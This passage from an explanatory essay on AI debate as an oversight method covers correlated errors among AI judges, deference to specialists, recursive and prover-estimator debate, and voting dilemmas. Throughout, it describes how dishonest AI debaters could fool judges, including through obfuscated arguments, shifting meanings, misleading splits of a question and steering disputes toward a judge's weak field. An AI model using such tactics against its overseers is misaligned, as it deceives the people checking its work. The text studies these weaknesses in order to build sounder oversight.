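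Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI models from seven families as judges. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

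Kohli also simulated judges that had the same individual error patterns as the real ones but voted independently. Their majority vote was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel and 71.8% for its best member. On two other language tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Comparing a panel with its best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody would know which judge was best without the correct answers.

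All nine models agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs and were wrong about 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about roughly 0.02%. A developer who treats a unanimous verdict from AI judges as near-proof that a debater is right could therefore be badly misled.

Choosing models from different companies helped little. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's main test all came from different companies, and a panel with only the best model from each family was worth 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Weighting votes by each model's accuracy raised the panel's score by only 0.2 points. Kohli estimated that groups of human annotators were worth four to six votes, assuming the annotators were interchangeable.

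Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found a similar limit with 28 models that checked facts, mathematics, computer code and common misconceptions. In their simplest model, every judge has the same accuracy *p* and the errors share a common cause. An endlessly large majority is still wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ),

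where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into the share of the curve below it. Here ρ measures the correlation between the judges' underlying impressions, not between their final votes, so it is not comparable with Kohli's figure. Models from different families had an average ρ of about 0.6. If each judge is right 80% of the time, the largest possible panel would still be wrong about 14% of the time.

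Li and Hai had more success setting the number of approvals a panel requires according to how serious a wrong acceptance was compared with a wrong rejection. This reduced the average penalty for errors from 60.25 under majority voting to 52.50 on their scale. Also accounting for correlations reduced it to 50.77. A debate panel could set its approval threshold the same way without knowing in detail how its judges' errors overlap, although it would need to know roughly how often the judges make each kind of error.

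Shared errors are especially dangerous when a panel has two outsiders and one specialist. If the economist and the epidemiologist always miss the same entomological flaws, the majority catches only 50% of them, because the two outsiders outvote the entomologist whenever they miss one. If the correlation between the outsiders' errors is 0.39, the majority catches 62%. A debater trained against the panel would look for flaws that both outsiders miss.

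The economist and the epidemiologist may make different mistakes about costs and infections but the same mistakes about mosquito eggs. An average correlation between their mistakes across the whole debate could hide this overlap, so researchers would need to measure the correlation separately for each field.

Building an AI panel from different fields may also be difficult. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small models mark answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning, given the correct answers. The best models scored 92–97% on mathematics but only 76–80% on a test of common sense. Models with the same strong and weak subjects cannot make up for each other's weaknesses as an entomologist and an economist might. The best jury of three beat the best single judge by just 0.06 percentage points.

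### Panels that judged a debate

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel in their experiments with unfamiliar science and technology. They formed the human panels by sorting the answers of judges who had separately read the same debate into 72 groups of three. Majority voting was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

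Most of this improvement came from the debate, since the same groups voted before and after reading it. Comparing the groups with individuals shows what voting added. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, about 59% of people were right after the debate, according to the published counts. By Condorcet's formula, a majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 63% of the time, very close to the actual result for majority voting. Weighting votes by confidence produced the right answer in only two more of the 72 groups, which could easily be luck.

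Majority voting helped groups in which most members had started with the true general belief. Their votes were right 83.3% of the time, compared with about 70% for individuals who held that belief. Where most members had started with the false belief, the vote was right 41.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for individuals. Condorcet's theorem predicts this pattern, since voting raises accuracy when individual judges are right more than half the time and lowers it when they are right less than half the time. A panel of one entomologist and two people who share a misconception about mosquitoes would resemble the groups that mostly started with the false belief.

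Discussion did not make people more accurate. In one experiment, small groups talked in an online chat for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. In another, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, not a significant change, and confidence again rose by five points. A panel that discusses a debate and then weights votes by confidence may therefore give extra weight to votes from people whose confidence was inflated by the discussion.

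Discussion among AI judges made some panels more accurate and others less accurate. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that used different models and different demographic personas. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the researchers required three copies to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of that drop came from panels in which two of the three judges were instructed to hold the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

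The AI judges tended to give in to the majority. In panels of three copies, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When agreement was required, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. When it was not required, lone judges with the true belief gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time, while lone judges with the false belief accepted one 17.7% of the time. In the diverse panels of seven, judges in the minority were more likely to move towards the right answer than away from it.

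Judges on a panel from different fields should not conform to the majority, because a specialist who spots a flaw will often be in the minority at first. Requiring agreement would put the most pressure on that specialist, the one judge who understands the premise.

Carro and colleagues call their panel results preliminary. The diverse panels differed in both models and personas, so it is unclear which helped, and they were more accurate than the others before the debate started. The researchers did not test voting with diverse panels. None of the personas had expertise in a particular field, which is the kind of diversity the mosquito question needs. The experiments show how lay judges and general-purpose models pool their opinions, but not whether they would recognise a specialist and listen to one.

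### What groups talk about

A specialist helps the other judges only by telling them something they do not know. Psychologists have found that groups are bad at drawing out such information. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each.

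In one condition, all the students read everything. In another, each student learned only two of candidate A's good points but all four of A's bad ones, along with all four of candidate B's good points and just one of B's bad ones. B therefore looked better to every student, although the four students in a group together had enough facts to see that A was better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. When members had only part of the information, groups tended to choose the candidate most of them had preferred at the start, and discussion did little to correct their views of the candidates.

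Stasser and Titus explained this partly by chance. Suppose each judge on a panel of three has a 30% chance of mentioning any relevant fact they know. A fact known to all three comes up 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time, and a fact known only to the entomologist comes up 30%. People are also more likely to mention facts that support the answer they already prefer. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, add that members may have too much information to remember, which is likely after a long debate.

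All the judges on a debate panel read the same transcript, so the facts they don't share come from each specialist's own knowledge. In the mosquito debate, all three judges could discuss the programme's price, but perhaps only the entomologist would know why a particular larvicide matters. If the entomologist doesn't mention it, the panel may spend its time discussing the price and base its vote on a premise that was never in doubt.

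One way to help a panel is to tell its members who is expert in what. In *Expert Role Assignment and Information Sampling During Collective Recall and Decision Making* (1995), Stewart and Stasser found that assigning expert roles helped groups share information that only one member knew. An economist who knows that the entomologist is the authority on mosquitoes can ask about the larvicide, and the entomologist has a reason to speak. This probably works only if the members cooperate, since people who compete may keep what they know to themselves.

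The panel's instructions may matter too. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* describes an experiment on whether groups overlook less unshared information when they think a problem has a demonstrably correct answer. Students discussed a murder mystery, and some believed they had enough evidence to solve it while others believed they did not. A debate panel could likewise treat a disputed premise as a problem to solve, by asking what evidence would settle it before anyone votes.

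These groups had an easier task than a panel of judges from different fields. A student who heard one of candidate A's good points could understand it immediately, but an economist who hears why a larvicide matters may still be unable to judge whether the explanation is right.

### Letting the specialist decide

Funding panels often handle gaps in expertise by deferring to whichever member knows the subject. Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow (2006), in *Beyond blind faith*, studied 12 panels that awarded fellowships in the social sciences and humanities, and conducted 81 interviews, mostly with panelists soon after their meetings. By custom, panelists gave the specialist on a topic the most say and judged each proposal by the standards of its own discipline. Challenging a specialist's judgment was the most common cause of conflict.

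One historian described wanting to dispute a colleague's opinion of a proposal about Russia. The colleague said eleven books in Russian already covered the subject, and the historian gave way. An anthropologist who felt unable to assess philosophy proposals always deferred to someone with expertise in the field. Lamont and colleagues describe panelists in this position as operating almost on "blind faith".

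Deference to specialists corrected some errors. An English professor admitted giving high marks to proposals from unfamiliar fields because they sounded exciting, until another panelist explained that the work was not original. Many panelists said they were harder on their own discipline because they knew enough to see its faults. Boudreau and colleagues similarly found that grant reviewers were more lenient toward proposals far from their own expertise. If outsiders are too lenient, letting the specialist decide makes the panel stricter on those proposals.

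Some specialists were less severe. Historians could freely criticise history proposals because their field usually won plenty of awards, but other panelists described two philosophers, whose field won few, as very eager to see philosophy on the list. An expert judging a debate can't win an award for a colleague, but may still want a premise from their own field to look well supported.

The interviews show how panelists thought they reached decisions, not whether the decisions were right. Every panelist believed the panel had identified the most deserving proposals, but the researchers had no independent measure of quality and relied mostly on participants' accounts of the meetings.

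In the three-judge example, the panel catches 90% of flaws if the two outsiders always follow the specialist, compared with 70% under majority voting. Deference can still beat voting if the panel sometimes follows the wrong judge. If the panel follows the specialist with probability *q* and otherwise follows someone who catches half of the flaws, it catches a share of 0.9*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), which is higher than 70% whenever *q* is above 0.5.

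A panel of judges from different fields risks leaving each specialist unchecked. One historian, the only expert in the field on a funding panel, was uncomfortable with how much the other panelists trusted that expertise, and hoped to be getting it right. On a debate panel, an entomologist who is convinced that Niterói's success will be repeated elsewhere could dismiss the evidence from Rio, and the other two judges would go along. A debater would then need to persuade only one judge of each premise, and training would reward arguments that appeal to that judge's particular beliefs.

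A second specialist in each field would provide some protection. If two entomologists each catch 90% of flaws and either can reject the premise, together they catch 99% if their errors are independent and about 95% if their errors have a correlation of 0.39. But if each also rejects 10% of sound premises, together they could reject as many as 19%. The mosquito panel would also grow from three people to six.

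The outsiders can still help without overruling the specialist. They can ask for reasons, check the arithmetic, point out when the specialist has ignored one debater's evidence, and watch for the specialist's general leaning. One panelist in the interviews checked his own scores, found that he had marked anthropology and history proposals lower than others, and told the panel.

Deference also requires the panel to agree on which field a premise belongs to. The claim that protection lasts ten years is about mosquitoes, but economic evaluations use it as an assumption. A debater who expects the entomologist to reject it could present it as a standard economic assumption, so that the panel defers to the economist instead.

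## Splitting a question so that each premise goes to its own expert

A panel has to work out which premise a debate depends on before it can defer to the right specialist. With decomposition, the debaters do this during the debate by narrowing the dispute to a single claim, which an expert in that claim's field can then judge.

### A debate that narrows to one claim

In 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people over physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report that the debates were unreliable as long as the debaters could write whatever they liked. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak part of their argument. Debate was unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about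 an hour on it.

The team therefore switched to recursive debate with fixed rules. Each round has four steps.

1. Each debater supports their position with two to four smaller claims, using at most 250 characters.
2. Each debater may object to particular claims in the other's argument or to its overall structure.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections they face.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round.

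The rounds end when the debate reaches a set depth or no challenged objections remain. The judge then rules on the last dispute, which should be very narrow, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate. The team had not settled who should choose the objection in step 4, so to be cautious they let the dishonest debater choose.

### Sending the last claim to a specialist

In the mosquito debate, the debater who favours releases starts with three premises, from entomology, epidemiology and economics. Suppose the opponent challenges the claim that *Wolbachia* will persist. The first debater might support it with two smaller claims, that the city's larvicide will not wipe out the infected mosquitoes and that their eggs will survive the dry season. If the opponent then challenges the claim about eggs, the rest of the debate is only about egg survival, and the organisers can send that claim to an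 entomologist. If the opponent had instead challenged the value of a lost working day, the organisers would have sent that claim to an economist.

When each premise goes to its own expert, the final claim is always in the judge's own field, so the mismatch no longer affects the verdict. No judge has to weigh a familiar premise against an unfamiliar one, so uneven discounting can't arise. Debaters also lose their reason to steer disputes towards a judge's weak field. This should reduce the share of wrong judgments that Irving's protocol with an error budget has to tolerate.

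One specialist still decides the outcome alone, as on a panel that defers to its experts. Debaters could learn what mistakes that specialist tends to make. No published experiment appears to have sent the last claim of a debate to a specialist in its field. Support for doing so comes from theory and from debates that used one kind of judge throughout.

### How little the judge has to read

Specialists' time is expensive, so it matters how many judgments a debate needs. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this by the number of bits of the question and the debate that the judge must read to reach the right verdict.

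In their main method, one debater writes out the result of every step in a long computation. The other either accepts it or points to one step as wrong. The judge reads which step that is, the result the first debater gave for it, and the two inputs to that step. Identifying one step out of *s* takes log₂ *s* bits, and the result and its inputs take one bit each, so the judge reads

log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

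For a computation of about a million steps, that comes to 23 bits, and doubling the length of the computation adds only one more.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that the judge can read this little for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. The problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some extra help that depends only on the question's length. The judge cannot read much less, because when the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits.

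Most of those bits only give the location of the disputed step, and the judge checks just that step. In a debate across fields, the organisers could use the location to decide which specialist to call. A specialist would still need much longer to assess a claim about egg survival than a judge needs to check one step of a computation. The proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability, so the opponent always knows where the error is.

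### Errors that neither debater can find

Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. In one of the physics debates, Barnes argued both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes was confident that, without friction, both jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Barnes could not find the flaw in an argument from Bernoulli's principle that one jet would reach farther.

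In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater argues for a false conclusion in so many steps that neither side can tell which step is wrong. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Their example from formal logic shows how to construct such an argument. To defend a false statement *F*, a debater picks an unrelated statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

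*A* is true.
If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

If *A* is true, the second claim is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So exactly one claim is false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether *A* is true. The debater can defend each claim in the same way, using another unknown statement. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 final claims, only one of which is false. An opponent who picks a path at random has about a 0.1% chance of reaching it.

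Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The judge cannot reject arguments for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Two of their honest arguments had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident in a final claim to side with the honest debater. A dishonest opponent can also say that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere.

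Writing out an AI system's argument in enough detail for people to check is often impractical. The system may reach its answer in a few steps that only another AI system can follow, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can check may be far too long to produce.

Sending claims to specialists does not solve this problem, because the specialists may not know where the error is either. The bacterium's decline in Rio, which is still only partly explained, shows how this could happen. Suppose a debater claims that the bacterium will persist in a third city because the larvicide will spare infected mosquitoes, their eggs will survive, and few uninfected mosquitoes will arrive from elsewhere. The opponent may have good reason to expect another failure without knowing which claim is false. If the opponent challenges a true one, the entomologist will correctly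 approve it and the false conclusion will win.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may only be able to trust an argument if checking random parts of it would reveal a flaw if the argument were wrong. Short arguments meet this condition, as do arguments so well supported that only a large number of flaws could overturn them.

### An opponent who gives probabilities

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, which removes the need for the opponent to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a corrected version.

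One debater, the prover, splits the answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false claims. The prover then picks a claim whose probability seems wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and a human judges the last one. The prover earns more when the estimator's error is larger, but loses if it names the wrong direction.

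Suppose an argument has 100 steps and both debaters know that exactly one is false, but not which. The estimator can then say, without contradiction, that each step is 99% likely to be true and that the conclusion is certainly false. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument like this unless it knows more than the estimator about where the error is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can match any dishonest prover on average with not much more computing power. But their bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims in each split. That factor is 512 for three claims and more than a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only for splits into a few parts.

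The estimator can also misuse this freedom to doubt. If a correct argument has 100 steps and needs every one, a dishonest estimator can give each step a 1% chance of being wrong and still declare the conclusion false. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each smaller claim from its true answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. A low ρ means small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole.

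For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning that conclusion requires discrediting a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. Someone who chose that quarter at random would discredit each favourable study with probability 1/4 and would be certain to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4.

In the mosquito example, the answer needs all three premises. If one premise is picked at random and made false, each premise has a 1/3 chance of changing, but the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 3. An answer that needs all *n* of its premises has a ρ of *n*, however strong the evidence for each.

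If the prover can offer only an unstable argument, the protocol tends to reject it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. On questions that span several fields, however, the protocol could reject many correct answers, because each extra field whose premise must hold makes the argument less stable. The original 2025 proof had an error in its definition of stability, which Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed before joining as authors.

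*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train language models with this protocol. It used two copies of a model with about a billion parameters on questions about long texts. The models did not learn to argue truthfully, and instead exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute this failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, rather than to the models' size. But their test cannot rule out size as a cause, since even before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. They also trained the estimator on correct answers for its individual claims, whereas the original protocol uses human judgment only at the end.

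### How many checks an argument needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same kinds of question. The first debater splits the claim into parts and says which are true. The opponent calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the parts, and if the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise the debate continues on a part that the opponent picks at random, with more weight given to the parts that matter more, so the opponent never has to know where the flaw is.

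If the conclusion is false, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false part, so the chance of catching the error over *d* rounds is at least 1/ρᵈ. In the drug example, a single round with ρ = 4 catches a false conclusion at least a quarter of the time. Eleven such debates, each ending in one expert check, would catch it more than 95% of the time, whether there are 99 studies or 9,900.

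This saves no work when an answer needs every premise. If each of the three mosquito premises depends on three further claims that must all hold, there are nine final claims, and a debate that checks one at random has a 1/9 chance of finding the only false one. Finding it with 95% probability would take 26 random checks, so asking specialists about all nine claims would take fewer checks.

Li and colleagues proved that honesty is the best strategy for each debater on every question, whatever the other does. The 2026 version of prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average across questions. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that learns about human judgments only by asking for them can do substantially better. This is consistent with the 23-bit result, which assumes that the opponent already knows where the error is. When the opponent does not know,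 most of the effort goes into finding the error.

### Specialists who can only rule out an answer

All of these protocols assume that someone can judge the final claim. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) require each specialist only to rule out answers in their own field. Suppose an AI system has to say which of several diseases a patient has, and each disease belongs to a different specialty. A cardiologist may be unable to make the diagnosis but still able to rule out heart disease. Yin and colleagues show how to measure the system's accuracy from such answers alone.

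For each question, the organisers pick one of the *K* options at random and ask the specialist in that field whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, the organisers record the option as ruled out. Because they picked it at random, the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong options.

Let *A* be the system's accuracy. The system never chooses the ruled-out option when it answers correctly. When it answers wrongly, it has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the one the specialist ruled out is 1/(*K* − 1). The share of questions on which the system chose the ruled-out option is therefore

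*q* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1),

which gives

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*.

With four options, a system that chose the ruled-out one 10% of the time has an accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%. Yin and colleagues use the rate at which the system avoided the ruled-out option, 1 − *q*, and write the formula as (*K* − 1)(1 − *q*) − (*K* − 2), which simplifies to the same expression.

A ruled-out option carries less information than a correct answer, so the estimate needs *n*(1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) ruled-out options to be as precise as it would be with *n* correct answers, where *K* is the number of options per question and *A* is the system's accuracy. That is 3.9 times as many for a system that is 70% accurate with four options, and 71 times as many for one that is 20% accurate with 16.

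Yin and colleagues tested the method on small OpenAI models. The table compares two estimates of accuracy with the accuracy they found using every correct answer. The first estimate used 300 ruled-out options (120 for GPQA), and the second combined the same number of correct answers with a larger set of ruled-out options. The figures are percentages, with the standard deviation across three runs.

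| Test | Every correct answer | Ruled-out options only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0 | 77.0 ± 12.5 | 78.0 ± 1.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7 | 92.7 ± 1.5 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.5 | 59.2 ± 3.8 | 65.1 ± 1.4 |
| MATH, with step-by-step reasoning | 83.9 | 80.4 ± 2.8 | 83.9 ± 0.8 |

The combined estimate was too high on GPQA because the correct answers sampled for it gave 64.2%. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, ruled-out options alone gave an accuracy of 10.8%, and a sample of correct answers gave 19.4%. Individual estimates on that set had a standard deviation of about 16 points, as expected from the formula.

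The researchers also used ruled-out options to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three tests, though some of the gain may have come from the search itself rather than from the ruled-out options.

No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues used the known answers to rule out options, so they never ruled out a correct one. If real specialists failed to recognise the correct option in their own field 10% of the time, then with four options, about 3% of the ruled-out options would be correct, and a system with 70% accuracy would appear to have 64%.

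The method also suits only those cross-field questions where each option belongs to one field, as in the medical example. The mosquito question has one answer that depends on every field. The method could still help there if the AI system has to identify the flawed premise. Yin and colleagues suggest something similar for software, where engineers can confirm that a bug is not in their own component. An entomologist could likewise say that the flaw is not in the entomology. Across many questions, such checks would show how often the system locates flaws correctly, but they would not settle whether one city should release mosquitoes.

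### What can go missing between the pieces

Every specialist can judge their own claim correctly and the conclusion can still be false. One cause is a term that means different things in different fields. An entomologist may agree that "protection lasts ten years", meaning that most mosquitoes still carry the bacterium. An economist may approve a calculation in which the same words mean that illness stays 75% lower for ten years. Both approve the claim they see, but the conclusion does not follow.

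Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem even with a single judge. One debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, whose displacement does increase, or the ice and air together, whose displacement does not. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

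Their solution was cross-examination. The system saves a copy of each debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. The opponent then attacks whichever step is false under that meaning or, if the copy's answers are inconsistent, shows the judge the contradiction. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably larger. In the mosquito debate, the opponent could ask an earlier copy what "protection" means and show the answer to both the entomologist and the economist.

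Premises can also be true separately but not together. The entomologist may agree that releases can establish the bacterium, and the economist may agree that a programme can cost $10 per person, but the $10 programme might release too few mosquitoes to establish the bacterium. If each premise has a 50% chance of holding, the chance that both do could be anything from 0% to 50%, depending on how they are related. Barnes and Christiano proposed that debaters answer each question on the assumption that the earlier answers are true. The economist would then estimate the cost of the programme that the entomologist had approved.

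Splitting a question this way requires the specialists to answer in order, each understanding what the previous one approved, and it requires a way to combine their answers. In their original proposal for debate, Irving and colleagues noted that zooming in on one consideration works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but might not work in general.

Correlated evidence is harder to detect. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give the example of ten research papers that each suggest an AI system is safe. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, together they may be little stronger evidence than one of them, even though they look strong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no good way to combine uncertain judgments that are correlated.

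The economic evidence on mosquito releases has the same weakness, because several evaluations took their effectiveness figure from the Yogyakarta research. If that figure does not apply to the city, they are all wrong. An economist who checks one may find nothing wrong with the economics, and the epidemiologist may never learn how many evaluations depend on the same trial.

Extra studies do not help if they share a hidden flaw, just as extra judges do not help if they make the same mistakes. If one flaw makes nine studies wrong in the same 5% of cases, their majority is wrong as often as any one of them, although each looks as reliable as an independent study. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post about an earlier version of prover-estimator debate, makes the same point about adding more evidence.

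Somebody also has to judge whether the split is good. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in a misleading way and then made only true claims within that breakdown. Barnes and Christiano responded by letting the debaters also contest, in each round, the question of which answer is better given all the claims. That question belongs to no single field, so it brings back the mismatch that the split was meant to remove. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily tell whether a split is valid.

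A generalist can often check that an answer follows from the premises listed, but may not notice that one is missing. If the debater who favours releases leaves out larvicides, an economist is unlikely to ask about them. The opponent can object to the omission, but the economist may not know whether it matters. One precaution would be to show every specialist the whole split before the debate narrows and ask what is missing. Even then, the split could omit something outside all three fields, such as whether residents would tolerate the releases.

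Experts may also disagree about the final claims. Bowkis and colleagues expect that some of the smaller questions will still require judgment, such as how much an experiment on one system reveals about another. An entomologist would have to make this kind of judgment to say how far Rio's experience applies to a different city. Splitting is still useful if the smaller question is easier to judge than the original. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight methods on tasks that are easy for a specialist to judge but hard for others, including tasks with correlated evidence.

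## Panels and decomposition compared on one question

A panel and a decomposition can reach opposite verdicts from the same three experts' opinions. Suppose the entomologist, the epidemiologist and the economist all read the whole mosquito debate, and each rejects a different premise. The programme is worthwhile only if every premise holds, so all three vote no. But two of the three experts accept each premise, so if they voted on the premises one at a time, the verdict would be yes.

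### The discursive dilemma

The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) repeats one of their examples, in which a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge thinks the contract was valid but unbroken, another thinks the defendant did what the contract forbade but the contract was invalid, and the third accepts both points. Each point has a majority, but two of the three judges would find the defendant not liable. According to *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017), the US Supreme Court faced this pattern in *Arizona v. Fulminante*, a case about a coerced confession.

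List and Pettit call it the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that reasons from premises to a conclusion. The group can vote directly on the answer, with each judge working out a view of the whole question, or it can vote on each premise and let the results determine the answer.

They also proved that no voting rule can accept every consistent combination of opinions, count all judges equally, treat every proposition the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group opinions. Voting premise by premise avoids contradiction by treating the answer differently from the premises, since judges don't vote on it directly.

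The dilemma cannot arise if an odd number of judges can stand in a line so that, for every premise and for the answer, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. Judges from different fields may be hard to line up this way, because if experts are strictest about their own field, as the medical school's grant competition suggested, each judge will tend to reject a different premise.

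### Which vote finds the truth

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, compared the two kinds of vote on questions that have a correct answer. Voting premise by premise is always better at reaching the truth for the right reasons, that is, without a mistake about any premise. This is because if most judges are right about all the premises, a majority must be right about each one, but a majority can be right about each premise even when most judges are wrong about at least one.

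If only the final answer matters, premise voting is still usually better. Bovens and Rabinowicz explain in *Democracy and Argument* that the exceptions tend to occur when the judges are few and not very competent and the premises are often false. Judges can then reject a false answer for the wrong reason, for example by doubting a true premise and missing the false one.

Their formulas show that this advantage can be small. Suppose the answer is yes only if two premises are both true, each premise is true half of the time, and three judges are each right about a premise 60% of the time. Voting on the answer is then right 73% of the time and voting on the premises 71%, while always answering no would be right 75% of the time. If the judges are each right about a premise 80% of the time, voting on the premises is right 90% of the time and voting on the answer 89%.

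The choice between voting on premises and voting on the answer also depends on which mistakes are worse. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, found premise voting best when wrong rejections are at least as serious as wrong acceptances. With three equally competent judges and two premises, voting on the answer becomes better once a wrong acceptance is more than θ / (1 − θ) times as serious as a wrong rejection, where θ is a judge's chance of being right about a premise. For judges who are right 70% of the time, the threshold is about 2.3. Developers who worry mainly about rewarding false answers in training might therefore prefer a vote on the answer.

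### Dividing the premises among specialists

In both kinds of vote, every judge assesses every premise. Christian List (2005), in *Group knowledge and group rationality*, described a form of decomposition in which each member instead judges only the premise they specialise in. The group takes a majority vote among the specialists on each premise and derives the answer from the results.

Dividing the work lets specialists make each judgment but leaves fewer people to make it. List calculated how much more accurate specialists must be to make up for their smaller numbers. If 51 people are each right 60% of the time about each of three premises, dividing them into three groups of 17, one per premise, is better once specialisation raises their accuracy above 66.8%. If they start at 75%, they need to reach 87.8%.

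Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, studied judges who become less accurate when they assess two premises instead of one. If three judges are each right 60% of the time when assessing both, having two of them assess only one premise each is better if it raises those two judges' accuracy above 64.8%. In the examples with groups of five to fifteen, the best plan never had more than three people assessing both premises. In their model, judges lose accuracy because their attention is divided. A judge from the wrong field would probably lose more, which strengthens the case for dividing the work.

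The result can depend heavily on which expert judges which premise. In the opening example, if each expert rejects the premise from their own field, the specialists reject all three premises and the answer is no. If each rejects a premise from someone else's field, the specialists accept all three and the answer is yes. The ordinary votes are the same in both cases.

The verdict can also depend on how finely the organisers split the question. Suppose *Wolbachia* will persist if the larvicide spares infected mosquitoes or if the city repeats the releases. One judge believes only the claim about larvicide, another believes only the claim about repeat releases, and the third believes neither. Two of the three judges think the bacterium will persist, but if they vote on the claims separately, each claim loses two to one. Bovens and Rabinowicz give an abstract version of this example and leave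 open how serious the problem is.

### The three methods on the mosquito question

The figures in this example are invented. Each of the three experts is a specialist on one premise and an outsider on the other two. Specialists accept 90% of sound premises and reject 90% of flawed ones. Outsiders accept 70% of sound premises and reject 50% of flawed ones. Errors are independent, and a false answer has exactly one flawed premise.

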